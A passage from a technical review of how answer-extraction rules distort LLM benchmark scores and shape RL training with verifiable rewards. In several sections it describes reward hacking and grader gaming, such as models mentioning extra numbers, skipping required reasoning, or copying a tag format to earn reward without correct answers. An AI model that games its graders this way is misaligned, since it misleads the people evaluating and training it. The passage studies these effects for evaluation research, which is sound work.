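| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| *A Sober Look*'s | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66.2 |
| Meaningless Latin text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 81.8 |

Shao and colleagues are right that format can't explain all of the improvement. Compared with the default prompt, the Latin text made 5.2 percent more of the responses readable but raised accuracy by 19.4 points. With "Math Problem:", accuracy rose even though fewer responses were readable. The critics have a better case with the prompt from *A Sober Look*, which made another 14.2 percent of responses readable and raised accuracy by 12.2 points. Most of that improvement could come from format, because some of the unreadable responses may have stated a right answer outside the box, but others may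 never have reached one.

Shao and colleagues have since softened their conclusion. The abstract of their February 2026 revision still reports the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, but they now write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Researchers still disagree about where those gains come from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, lists prior exposure to the test among the possible causes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Memorised problems would raise scores under any extraction rule.

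Comparing stored responses from before and after training would show how much of a gain comes from the grader, and Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release them. Lyu generated such responses from several public models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two models trained from it. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96 to 97 percent of the responses with a readable answer contained a box, both before and after training. Two extractors that read only the box therefore measured almost the same gain as one that also read answers in the text. For these models and prompts, moving the answer into a box explains almost none of the improvement in maths.

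## Regrading multiple-choice and other short answers

Although each answer on a multiple-choice test is one of a few letters, a model that reasons before it answers often mentions several of them, so the grader needs a rule for which one counts. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes a benchmark whose own grading programs use opposite rules.

The MMAD benchmark shows a model pictures of industrial parts and asks questions such as whether a part is defective. Eleven of its 13 released graders keep the last matching letter in a response, and the other two keep the first. The choice made almost no difference to five ordinary models, which wrote two option letters in only 19 of 8,350 responses. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, scored 78.4 percent under the last-letter rule and 68.9 percent under the first-letter rule on the same responses.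 The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is 6.4 to 13.1 points.

### Choosing between the first letter and the last

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking tends to restate the options while it reasons. A response might read, "The options are (A) Yes and (B) No. The surface is smooth, so the answer is B." The first-letter rule would extract A from the list of options, although the model answered B. The last-letter rule extracted the model's stated answer in all 1,666 cases that Hasan and Lwowski compared, and the first-letter rule extracted a different one in 15.9 percent. Since these questions have only two options, every difference changes whether the response is marked correct. A net loss of 9.5 points therefore means the first-letter rule missed correct answers in about 12.7 percent of responses and credited wrong ones in about 3.2 percent.

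The last-letter rule works here because the model stops soon after answering. If it wrote "The answer is B, because a defective part would have needed option A", the rule would extract A. It would then wrongly mark the response incorrect if the gold answer is B and correct if it is A. The first-letter rule would grade this response correctly.

Graders in other studies also differ on this point. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, takes the last option letter in the final 300 characters of a response. *EffGen* takes the first letter if the final answer contains several.

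A first-letter rule can also misread models that don't reason at length. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models and 48,662 questions. On one task in the SECURE benchmark, the security model Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the options in 950 of 1,072 responses. In one of these, the extractor took A from the repeated list, although the model had not chosen an option. Primus-Merged scored 48 points below its peers on SECURE, but some of that gap may reflect ability, since the comparison is between models rather than extraction rules.

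The last letter in a response may not be an answer either. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to five open reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In one response, the last-letter rule extracted a C that was a unit of measurement in an option's text.

Unfinished responses are a more common problem. Qwen3-8B failed to finish its reasoning within 4,096 tokens on 6.2 percent of the questions. The last-letter rule still found a letter in more than 95 percent of those responses and marked 42.1 percent of them correct. Up to 2.6 points of the model's overall score could therefore come from responses that never reached an answer. Random guessing among four options would be correct only 25 percent of the time, so the last option mentioned was often the one the reasoning supported, even though the model had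 not given it as a final answer.

### Reading only the start or the end

Some graders search only part of the response for the answer. MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, searches the entire response, while its successor MMMU-Pro searches only the text after the last "Answer:". According to Hasan and Lwowski, neither benchmark's paper mentions the change.

Berriche and colleagues measured how much such a restriction can matter for answers longer than a letter. The cybersecurity benchmarks CTI-Bench and AthenaBench ask for a CVSS vector, a string of codes describing a software vulnerability's severity. AthenaBench's extractor reads only the final line. CTI-Bench's prompt asks for the vector on the final line, but its extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the response.

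The researchers applied both rules to the same stored responses from ten models. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 of the 10,000 responses, and the rules disagreed on 30.4 percent of those. They never disagreed on GPT-5.4's responses but did on 96.5 percent of Primus-Merged's. In one example, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then continued with unrelated text about a course, so the final-line rule found nothing. The audit doesn't report how many of the disputed vectors were correct, so the 30.4 percent measures disagreement, not lost accuracy.

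AthenaBench also grades only the final line of a response in its task of identifying the attack techniques described in a report. A model that names the right techniques in its reasoning but leaves them off that line gets no credit. Scores on this task varied by up to 40 points across three prompt styles. Because each prompt produced new responses, however, Berriche and colleagues classify the variation as prompt sensitivity rather than an extraction error.

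RedSage-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, reports three scores for the same multiple-choice responses. Exact matching requires the response to consist of the correct letter alone, prefix matching requires it to begin with that letter, and pattern matching searches for an answer in the text. These are the results for five of the ten models, in percent:

| Model | Exact | Prefix | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
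| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter first and then continued in prose. Its scores of 0.3 and 80.0 percent therefore differ because exact matching rejects any added text, not because the letter was in the wrong place. GPT-OSS-20B provides clearer evidence that position affects scores. It almost never began with the correct letter, but pattern matching found correct answers in about a quarter of its responses. Prefix matching favours models that answer before they reason, but Wei and colleagues found that reasoning after the answer gave almost no benefit.

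### Guessing when there is no letter

The rest of Hasan and Lwowski's audit concerns fallbacks, which don't depend on where the answer appears. They ran the official scoring code of eight published benchmarks on stored responses from five open vision-language models, each small enough to run on one 16 GB graphics card. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was an additional model.

Human readers labelled the answers given in 130 MMAD responses without seeing the gold answer or any grader's verdict. A language model labelled the same responses and agreed with the human label on 127. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.956, where 1 is perfect. Two human readers agreed on 38 of 40 shared responses, a kappa of 0.91. The responses came from Pixtral-12B and Llama-3.2-11B, the two models that often failed to give a letter, so these labels aren't evidence about the comparison of first and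 last letters.

When MMAD's grader finds no letter in a response, it picks the option with the closest spelling, even if the two are barely similar. For a question about whether a part was defective, it converted "The object is a nail" into "Yes", which was the gold answer. Pixtral gave no letter in 29 percent of its responses and Llama in 37 percent. They scored 65.6 and 74.1 percent with this fallback, compared with 44.4 and 52.2 percent when the researchers marked such responses wrong. The other three models always gave a letter, so their scores didn't change.

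Most of the extra credit was undeserved. Among the 110 labelled responses without a letter, the model had committed to an option in only 23 percent, but the fallback marked 72 percent correct. Marking them all wrong would deny credit to the 17 percent that stated the correct answer in words, such as "No."

Matching by spelling can also lower a score. The grader for PMC-VQA, a medical-image benchmark, compares spelling even when it has already found a letter. For Llama, this matching added 2.0 points by filling in missing answers but subtracted 21.0 by replacing answers the grader had already extracted. Nearest-option matching lowered the model's score by 19 points on PMC-VQA, although it raised the same model's score by 22 on MMAD.

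When other benchmarks can't read an answer, they choose an option at random or assume that the answer is "yes". A random choice inflates scores less when there are more options, since fewer guesses are right. MathVision marks unreadable responses wrong, so its fallback added nothing to the five models' scores, even though they failed to give a readable answer in 54 to 69 percent of cases.

One alternative is to ignore the generated text and pick the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, but this has its own bias. On OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, Llama gave the highest probability to A on 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct only 29 percent of the time. Llama scored 40.3 percent this way and 56.5 percent with nearest-option matching.

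A grader can also leave unreadable responses out of the average. In a CTI-Bench task that Berriche and colleagues examined, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its accuracy is 100 percent under CTI-Bench's rule but 0.2 percent if every question is counted.

Some fallback rules for extracting answers depend on where a letter appears in the response. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, reproduces the extraction code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. When that code can't find a phrase such as "answer is", it takes the last standalone letter from A to J. Most models in the study followed the intended format in about 98 percent of their responses, so the fallback would seldom affect their scores.

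### Correct answers in an unexpected form

ScienceQA's grader accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Of the 507 Llama responses it couldn't parse, 460 contained the form with parentheses. Accepting both formats raised Llama's score from 44.8 to 74.3 percent, and Hasan and Lwowski attribute the entire 29.5-point gain to the difference in format.

That figure understates the effect because the original grader picks an answer at random when it can't parse a response, while the corrected one marks the responses it still can't parse as wrong. The correction adds about 35 points if both graders pick at random and about 60 if neither does. Much of the original score came from lucky random picks, often on questions that Llama had answered legibly.

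How often text patterns fail to find an answer depends heavily on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of small models as graders, reports that on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the patterns failed on 97.6 percent of responses from EuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter model. Larger models don't always have lower failure rates, though. On GPQA, the rate was 21.2 percent for Apertus 70B and 4.9 percent for Apertus 8B.

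Reasoning also makes answers harder to extract. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using four kinds of prompt. Four annotators identified the answers in 1,000 responses to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and agreed closely (average kappa 0.985). The researchers then compared these labels with the answers extracted by text patterns and by xFinder, a language model trained for the task.

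This table shows the results for prompts that required a fixed answer format and for prompts that asked for reasoning. The xFinder kappas are for its larger version, and the accuracy figures are averages over the eight models on MMLU-Redux.

| Measure | Fixed format | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns' agreement with humans (kappa) | 0.979 | 0.843 |
| xFinder's agreement with humans (kappa) | 0.984 | 0.897 |
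| Responses in which patterns found no answer (%) | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Accuracy measured with patterns (%) | 57.7 | 57.6 |
| Accuracy measured with xFinder (%) | 58.0 | 60.3 |

Reasoning raised measured accuracy by 2.3 points when xFinder was used to extract the answers, and by 3.6 points in science and mathematics subjects, but it made no difference when the patterns were used. Reasoning leads models to state their answers in more varied forms, which the patterns often fail to recognise. A developer who chose prompts by the pattern score would therefore have no reason to prefer the ones that let the model reason.

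### When the reasoning and the letter disagree

Sometimes the final letter is easy to find but contradicts the model's reasoning. In one example from Molfese and colleagues, a model states that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which is option A, and then concludes "Answer: B. Africa". Their annotators labelled such responses as having no valid answer. By that standard, a grader that reads the final letter would wrongly give credit if B were the gold answer.

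Molfese and colleagues tested whether xFinder, a trained extractor, could detect responses whose final answers contradicted their reasoning. They created these by using another language model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, to replace the final answers in existing responses, then checked the results by hand and kept 1,000. The larger version of xFinder marked only 1.9 percent as invalid, and the smaller version 0.6 percent. On another 1,000 responses that argued for several answers, the rates were 10.9 percent for the larger version and 0.9 percent for the smaller.

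These responses resemble those in Liu's and Garcia's experiments, where the working supported one answer and a closing sentence gave another. The researchers constructed them deliberately, so the results don't show how often such contradictions occur in ordinary evaluations.

### When rankings survive

A grader can get every score wrong without changing which model comes first. When Hasan and Lwowski changed only the fallback, they found no robust change in the ranking of the five models. A different model came first on MMMU when they marked unreadable responses wrong, but the difference between the top models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Changing which spellings the grader accepts had a larger effect, moving Llama from last to fourth on ScienceQA.

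Jo and colleagues found less stable rankings. On MMLU, Qwen3-8B ranked above Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B under a strict rule that matched a few set phrases. Under a rule that accepted more phrases, the 14B model came first and the 8B model third. Models also scored highest under different rules: Qwen3-8B under the last-letter rule, the two larger Qwen3 models under the rule that accepted more phrases, and a distilled Llama model under a rule that matched letters in parentheses.

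The differences between rules were larger on MMLU-Pro. The table gives accuracy in percent, with "R1" marking models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few set phrases | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| Letter in parentheses | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 38.0 | 41.3 |
| Last single letter | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
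| More set phrases | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 37.6 | 53.5 |

R1-Qwen3-8B leads R1-Llama-8B by 3.1 points under the last-letter rule and by 15.9 points under the rule with more phrases. Some of the differences may arise because the paper's printed pattern for letters in parentheses covers only A to D, although MMLU-Pro has up to ten options. This may be why all three Qwen3 models scored about 47 percent under that rule.

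Jo and colleagues also gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and had it answer again. On MMLU, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over each model's best extraction rule and ranked the three Qwen3 models by size. They take the new order as a sign that the earlier one was an artefact of extraction, but a larger model needn't score higher on every test. Answering again can also settle questions that the original response left open, so the gain isn't purely from better extraction.

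Rankings changed little after a much larger correction in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which introduces BenchHub, a collection of existing benchmarks. The researchers told 15 open models to box their answers and initially marked unboxed Korean responses wrong. Gemma-3-4B omitted the box in 97.99 percent of its Korean responses and 13.33 percent of its English ones. The researchers then added rules for common Korean ways of stating an answer and rescored the same responses. They report that the failure rate fell to 1.14 percent for this model and from 66.77 to 14.81 percent for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

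The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.99 overall and at least 0.98 in every group of categories. With 15 models, the correlation would be 0.99 if one model moved two places and two others moved one place each. Most of the models had boxed nearly all their answers from the start, so their order was unlikely to change much. The correlation can therefore be this high even when one model's score is seriously wrong.

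The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures and found only two with a valid answer the extractor had missed. However, another of their tables lists 43.40 percent of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses as having neither a box nor an answer the rules could read. That conflicts with the 1.14 percent, so the size of the improvement for this model is uncertain.

Rankings changed far more when Berriche and colleagues standardised whole evaluations. Nine of their ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. But the researchers also changed prompts, length limits and other settings, which required new responses, so it is unclear how much of the movement came from extraction.

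### Which effects reward placement

The table sorts the main effects by how a model could raise its score without answering more questions correctly. The last column describes the behaviour that training could encourage if a developer used the rule as a reward.

| Type of effect | Rule | Behaviour that could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Position | First letter in the response | Not restating the options before answering |
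| Position | Last letter in the response | Not mentioning other options after answering |
| Position | Final line only | Stopping after the answer |
| Position | Correct letter must come first | Answering before reasoning |
| Fallback | Nearest option by spelling | Writing text that resembles a common answer |
| Fallback | Unreadable responses left out | Giving readable answers only to easy questions |
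| Spelling | No parentheses accepted | Leaving out the parentheses |

Position effects reward placement directly. A fallback rewards placement only if it is itself positional, as with MMLU-Pro's last-letter step. *Don't Blink* also uses a positional fallback: when its grader finds no letter, it chooses the option whose text appears latest in the response. Spelling rules reward particular wording, which a model can often use anywhere in the response.

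Lyu found that models trained with reinforcement learning put their answers where extractors look, even on subjects outside their training. The study compared four models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, with versions that lacked this training. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher when graded with extractors from public code. With an extractor that also accepted answers stated in the text, the gain on the same responses was only 4.0 points, so 82 percent of the original gain came from the format.

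In a slightly wider set of models, 26.6 percent of responses with a readable answer contained a box before training, and 58.3 percent did after it. The untrained models wrote most of their answers in prose, where a box-only extractor couldn't find them. When language models read a sample of the full responses instead, they attributed 77 percent of the gain to format. They still attributed 79 percent to format when the prompt asked for a box.

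The 82 percent figure covers only comparisons that showed a clear gain under the extractors, and it falls to 75 percent when Lyu includes every comparison with a non-zero gain. Lyu also chose to apply the box-reading extractors to these benchmarks, although the extractors' developers had not. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained by a different method, almost none of the gain came from format, because the untrained version already boxed its answers when asked.

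A box marks an answer wherever it appears, so moving an answer into one is different from moving it to the end.

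## Training runs that use an extraction rule as the reward

Lyu compared models that other developers had already trained. Training copies of one model with different extraction rules as the reward shows more directly what a model learns from each rule. One researcher did this in a small exploratory experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The researcher trained each copy with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight responses per problem and a limit of 512 tokens per response. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside an answer tag.

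### How accurately three rules read the answers

The researcher compared three rules: one gives credit if the gold answer appears anywhere in the response, one takes the last number, and one reads only the answer tag. The researcher checked them against the final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, identified in 500 responses. By the model's readings, 140 responses were right, so true accuracy was 28.0 percent.

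| Rule | False credit (responses) | Missed credit (responses) | Reported accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold found anywhere | 57 | 5 | 38.4 |
| Last number | 5 | 12 | 26.6 |
| Answer tag | 2 | 96 | 9.2 |

The last-number rule came closest because it made few errors of either kind. The researcher checked the judge against 50 hand-labelled responses. The judge matched 48 of the labels, and the researcher traced both disagreements to slips in the hand labels, such as typing 3546 for 3456. Even with no errors in 50, the judge's true error rate could be as high as 6 percent, or about 29 responses in 500. That is more than the 17 errors counted for the last-number rule, so that rule's exact error rate is uncertain, but the other two rules are clearly worse.

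The counts also indicate what each rule would encourage if used as a reward. Searching for the gold answer anywhere credited 57 of the 360 wrong responses, so a model could gain by mentioning more numbers. The last-number rule credited only five. To exploit it, a model would have to end on the gold answer while committing to a different one, which is hard to do deliberately without knowing the gold answer. The rule also missed 12 right answers, which creates a stronger incentive to stop writing after the answer. The tag rule missed 96 of 140 right answers, so a model could more than triple its reward just by using the tag.

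### Rewarding the format without checking the answer

The first training run rewarded any response that used the answer tag, whatever number was inside. The second rewarded any response that contained the gold answer anywhere in its text. The third combined the two rewards, weighting accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. The table shows results on held-out problems before and after 100 steps, in percent.

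| Reward | Format compliance | Last-number accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8 → 100.0 | 22.8 → 2.5 |
| Gold found anywhere | 39.0 → 6.2 | 25.8 → 33.5 |
| Both combined | 39.0 → 83.8 | 25.8 → 32.5 |

With the format-only reward, the model learned the format perfectly but almost stopped giving correct answers. The researcher suggests that once nearly every response earned the reward, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and nothing kept accuracy up. That could explain why accuracy never recovered, but accuracy had already fallen to 6.0 percent by step 20, while the model was still learning the format. A more likely cause of the fall is that a tag containing any number received the same reward as one that followed careful work. The prompt contained an example tag with 42 inside, which the model could have copied for every problem. The researcher did not report response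 lengths or the contents of the tags, so this explanation is a guess.

When the model was trained with the second reward, its reward rose by 12.1 points, but its last-number accuracy rose by only 7.7. The model may have learned partly to mention more numbers. It also almost stopped using the tag, which earned no reward. However, in a preliminary run with the same reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model used the tag more often after training, so the drop in tag use isn't inevitable.

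The researcher had expected the model to improve its format at the expense of accuracy in the combined run, but both improved. *What Broke & Why* warns against adding the two rewards this way, because a model that can't yet solve the problems may learn only to earn the format reward. It recommends rewarding format only when the answer is right. verl's partial reward for a wrong answer with the expected marker has the same risk. The model in the combined run could already solve about a quarter of the problems, which may be why its accuracy still improved.

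A format-only reward did much less harm to a larger model. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems, each requiring the model to filter and transform a range of integers and then compute a result such as a count. Any response that stated an explicit final answer within the length limit earned the reward, whether or not the answer was correct. The share of sampled responses with an answer line rose from 77 to 99 percent, and their accuracy rose from 42.5 to 60.3 percent.

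Easier extraction can't explain all of that gain. Chaudhry's extractor falls back to the last integer when it finds no answer line or box, so a response that already ended on the right number gained nothing from adding the line. Some of the improvement must have come from responses that had previously ended on a different number or never reached an answer. Chaudhry ran this control only once, and it differs from the smaller experiment in model, task and length of training, so it is unclear why accuracy didn't fall.

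### Separating better answers from better formatting

When the researcher used the answer-tag rule as the reward, the score rose from 10.0 to 27.0 percent while format compliance rose from 41.7 to 89.0 percent. At the start, 10.0 / 41.7, or 24 percent, of the tagged responses earned credit. If that share had stayed the same, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to

$$0.890 \times \frac{0.100}{0.417} \approx 0.213.$$

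Formatting would therefore account for 11.3 of the 17.0 points, or about two thirds. The true share is probably higher, because last-number accuracy, which doesn't depend on the tag, rose only 1.7 points, from 26.5 to 28.2 percent. If those 1.7 points were the only real improvement, formatting would account for about 90 percent of the rise.

Chang and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained to put the answer after `####`. The table compares each model's gain on GSM8K under the rule used for its reward with its gain under a more flexible rule. The flexible rule is the last-number rule for the 0.5B model and the marker rule with a last-number fallback for the others.

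| Model | Gain under the rewarded rule | Gain under the flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B (three seeds) | 19.5 to 20.5 | 3.7 to 4.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B's apparent gain came entirely from format, while about a fifth of OLMo's gain remained under the flexible rule. Format also tends to improve early. In the format-only run, compliance reached 96.7 percent within 20 steps, and Lyu cites a report from Xiaomi's language-model team that the first steps of its training mainly taught the model to adapt to the extraction function. But a change in format doesn't prove that the reward caused it, because CRISP moved Qwen3's answers to the expected line without rewarding correct answers.

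### The most accurate rule and the worst trained model

The researcher trained one copy of the 0.5B model with each of the three rules as the reward, then had the judge grade the models' responses to the same 50 test problems. The models used greedy decoding in this test, which always picks the most probable next token, and sampling during training, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The table gives the results for both.

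| Reward | Correct out of 50 (greedy, judge) | Accuracy in percent (sampled, last number) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 23 | 26.5 |
| Gold found anywhere | 23 | 34.3 |
| Last number | 16 | 32.5 |
| Answer tag | 24 | 28.2 |

The copy trained with the last-number rule solved 32 percent of the test problems, against 46 percent for the untrained model. If the two results were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 5. Because both models answered the same problems, a more sensitive test would compare how many problems each solved that the other didn't, but the researcher didn't report those counts. If the untrained model alone solved 10 problems and the trained model alone solved 3, for example, a gap that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. The trained model in this comparison was also the worst of three,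 each from a single training run.

Under sampling, the same copy improved by 6 points, although this comparison favours it because the reward and the metric use the same rule. The researcher's explanation is that GRPO improves the average sampled response without protecting the most probable one. In Chaudhry's format-only run, sampled accuracy also rose, by 17.8 points, while greedy accuracy fell from 67.3 to 63.7 percent. In another of Chaudhry's runs, which gave rewards at random, greedy accuracy fell to 47.7 percent, so a greedy loss of 14 points can occur without any particular extraction rule causing it.

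The researcher also read the responses to questions that the untrained model got right and the copy trained with the last-number rule got wrong. The trained copy still reasoned step by step, and almost all its errors were small slips, such as adding incorrectly or forgetting a percentage. The responses showed no sign that it had learned to manipulate the last number. However, reading them could reveal only a strange ending, not the readout shortcut.

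### How much the training seed can matter

Chang and colleagues found that the training seed, which fixes the random choices in a run, can greatly change the result. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps to put answers either after `####` or in a box, changing the prompt and the extractor together. They then asked every copy for answers in both formats, and repeated the experiment with five seeds.

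Before training, the model put a number after `####` in 95.45 percent of its responses when asked. After training with boxes, that rate changed by −35.3, −69.8, +2.5, −35.9 and −74.4 points across the five seeds. Nearly all the responses without the requested marker had a box instead. The rate also fell for the same four seeds under two other wordings of the request. A grader that accepts only `####` could record this change in format as a large loss of mathematical ability.

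Copies trained with `####`, however, still used a box at least 99.55 percent of the time when asked for one, perhaps because Qwen had already learned to use boxes. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked solutions that differed only in the marker around the final answer. Changing the marker reversed the models' preferred format with all three seeds, so a model can learn a format preference separately from the mathematics.

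How a reward compares answers seems to matter much less than which part of the response it extracts them from. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five rewards: exact matching, numerical tolerance, symbolic equality and two language-model judges of different sizes. Each trained model then answered 1,819 problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, and all five rewards scored the same responses. Every model gained between 28.4 and 33.2 points, and the five estimates of any one model's gain differed by at most 1.1 points.

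This is weaker evidence about extraction than it appears. Fetanat counted a problem as solved if a scorer accepted any of 32 responses, so a scorer could miss most of the correct responses and still give full credit. The untrained model's score of 61 to 65 percent is also surprisingly low. In Chang and colleagues' test, the same model solved about 92 percent of GSM8K with a single attempt under the flexible rule. That GSM8K accuracy would give 67 percent on Fetanat's set even if every MATH-500 answer were wrong. Something common to all five scorers, such as the prompt or a length limit, may have kept correct answers from being counted before training.

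### Medical answers outside the requested structure

An extraction rule can also let a model ignore instructions about its reasoning. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied this with multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The prompt asked for reasoning inside a thinking tag and a letter inside an answer tag. Some responses stated the answer in the thinking tag with no reasoning, and others put the reasoning before that tag.

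Tarek and Beheshti call both behaviours reward hacking. But a grader that checks only the final letter gives these responses the same credit as properly structured ones with the same final letter, so a model can skip or misplace the reasoning without penalty.

Their composite reward starts with 1 point for a correct answer in the right format and 0 for a wrong answer in the right format. A wrong answer in the wrong format gets −1. The definition doesn't cover a correct answer in the wrong format. The reward then subtracts two penalties:

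- One applies when the text in the thinking tag closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A second model measures the similarity, and the result has a weight of 0.5.
- The other applies when too many words come before the thinking tag, with a weight of 0.3.

Two models with about 3 billion parameters were trained on 1,000 questions and tested on 200 questions from the same exam collection and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives accuracy and the share of responses that violated the required structure, both in percent.

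| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam violations | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama, composite reward | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| Qwen, untrained | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen, composite reward | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

The penalties appear to have helped Qwen, which had far fewer violations on both tests than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Its 6-point gain in exam accuracy could be due to chance, since the exam had 200 questions. Llama's results are mixed. The untrained version had the fewest violations on both tests, and training with the composite reward produced the most violations and the lowest accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

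The violation rate comes from the same two checks that supply the penalties, so the metric is again not independent of the reward. A model could lower the rate by padding its thinking text until it no longer resembled a stock phrase. Early answers were also rare to begin with. In a separate test of different thresholds, at most 1 percent of responses triggered the early-answer check without the composite reward, while 13 percent put too much text before the tag. With the composite reward, the overall violation rate in that test fell to 2 percent, almost entirely because fewer responses put too much text before the tag.

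Human readers preferred the composite-reward version of Llama, but Tarek and Beheshti compared it with the model before fine-tuning, so the preference may reflect fine-tuning in general. The effect of the penalties beyond the rest of the training is also unclear, because the paper describes the fine-tuned baseline both as supervised fine-tuning and as including RLVR.

### The missing before-and-after experiment

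None of these experiments tested whether a positional reward makes a model more likely to copy the last number. No published experiment appears to have trained matched models under different extraction rules and measured how often they copy distractors before and after training.

The nearest measurement comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They tested how far a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token and checking how likely the final answer already was. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of that answer after *k* of *T* tokens, their measure is

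$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big),$$

where JS is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A value near zero means that the reasoning hardly changed the answer's probability. After RLVR, the measure had fallen on 19 of 40 reasoning tasks for Qwen2.5-3B, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

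This shows that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model uses its reasoning, but can't detect the readout shortcut. A model that copied the last number would often score high, because cutting off the end of the reasoning would remove that number. Yu and colleagues also didn't vary the extraction rule.

A direct test could start with two copies of a model that sometimes copies a distractor and sometimes rejects it. Liu calls the tendency to reject a new wrong number the model's content gate and measures it as 1 minus the copying rate. Liu's 1.5B Qwen would be a poor choice because it already copied some distractors 95 percent of the time, so that rate could hardly rise. Qwen2.5-3B followed Garcia's wrong endings 63 percent of the time, so its rate would have room to rise or fall.

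Both copies would first learn to use an answer tag, so later differences wouldn't simply reflect format learning. One would then train with a reward based on the last number in its response and the other with a reward based on the tagged answer, using the same prompts, problems and seeds. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that at least five seeds would be needed.

The two rules would also have to disagree on some training responses, which they wouldn't if every response ended with the tagged answer. Even in the audit of 500 responses, the last-number rule differed from the judge on only 3.4 percent. If those errors were independent, about 24 percent of groups of eight would contain at least one, enough to affect some GRPO updates but probably too few for a clear result. Asking the model to check its answer or restate the question's quantities after the tag would make disagreements more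 common.

Before and after training, the researchers would insert a wrong number after the correct one in otherwise unchanged reasoning and record how often each copy repeated the wrong number. They would vary the wording, as Liu did, and use an answer marker that neither copy had seen in training. Human readers would separately grade ordinary responses by their committed answers. With 500 test problems and a copying rate near 60 percent, the researchers could distinguish a difference of about 6 points between two copies from sampling error, but not from variation between seeds.

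If copying rose more under the last-number reward across most seeds, the extraction rule would be the likely cause. An equal rise under both rewards would more likely be caused by something the two training runs shared.

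## Theory and controlled training with rewards that are sometimes wrong

Without a direct test of whether a positional reward increases copying, the best guides are theory and training runs with graders whose faults are known. Let *a* be the share of responses whose committed answer is right, *c* the share of right responses that the grader credits, and *f* the share of wrong responses that it credits. The expected reward is the probability of a right answer times the rate of credit for right answers, plus the probability of a wrong answer times the rate of false credit:

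$$E[R] = ac + (1-a)f.$$

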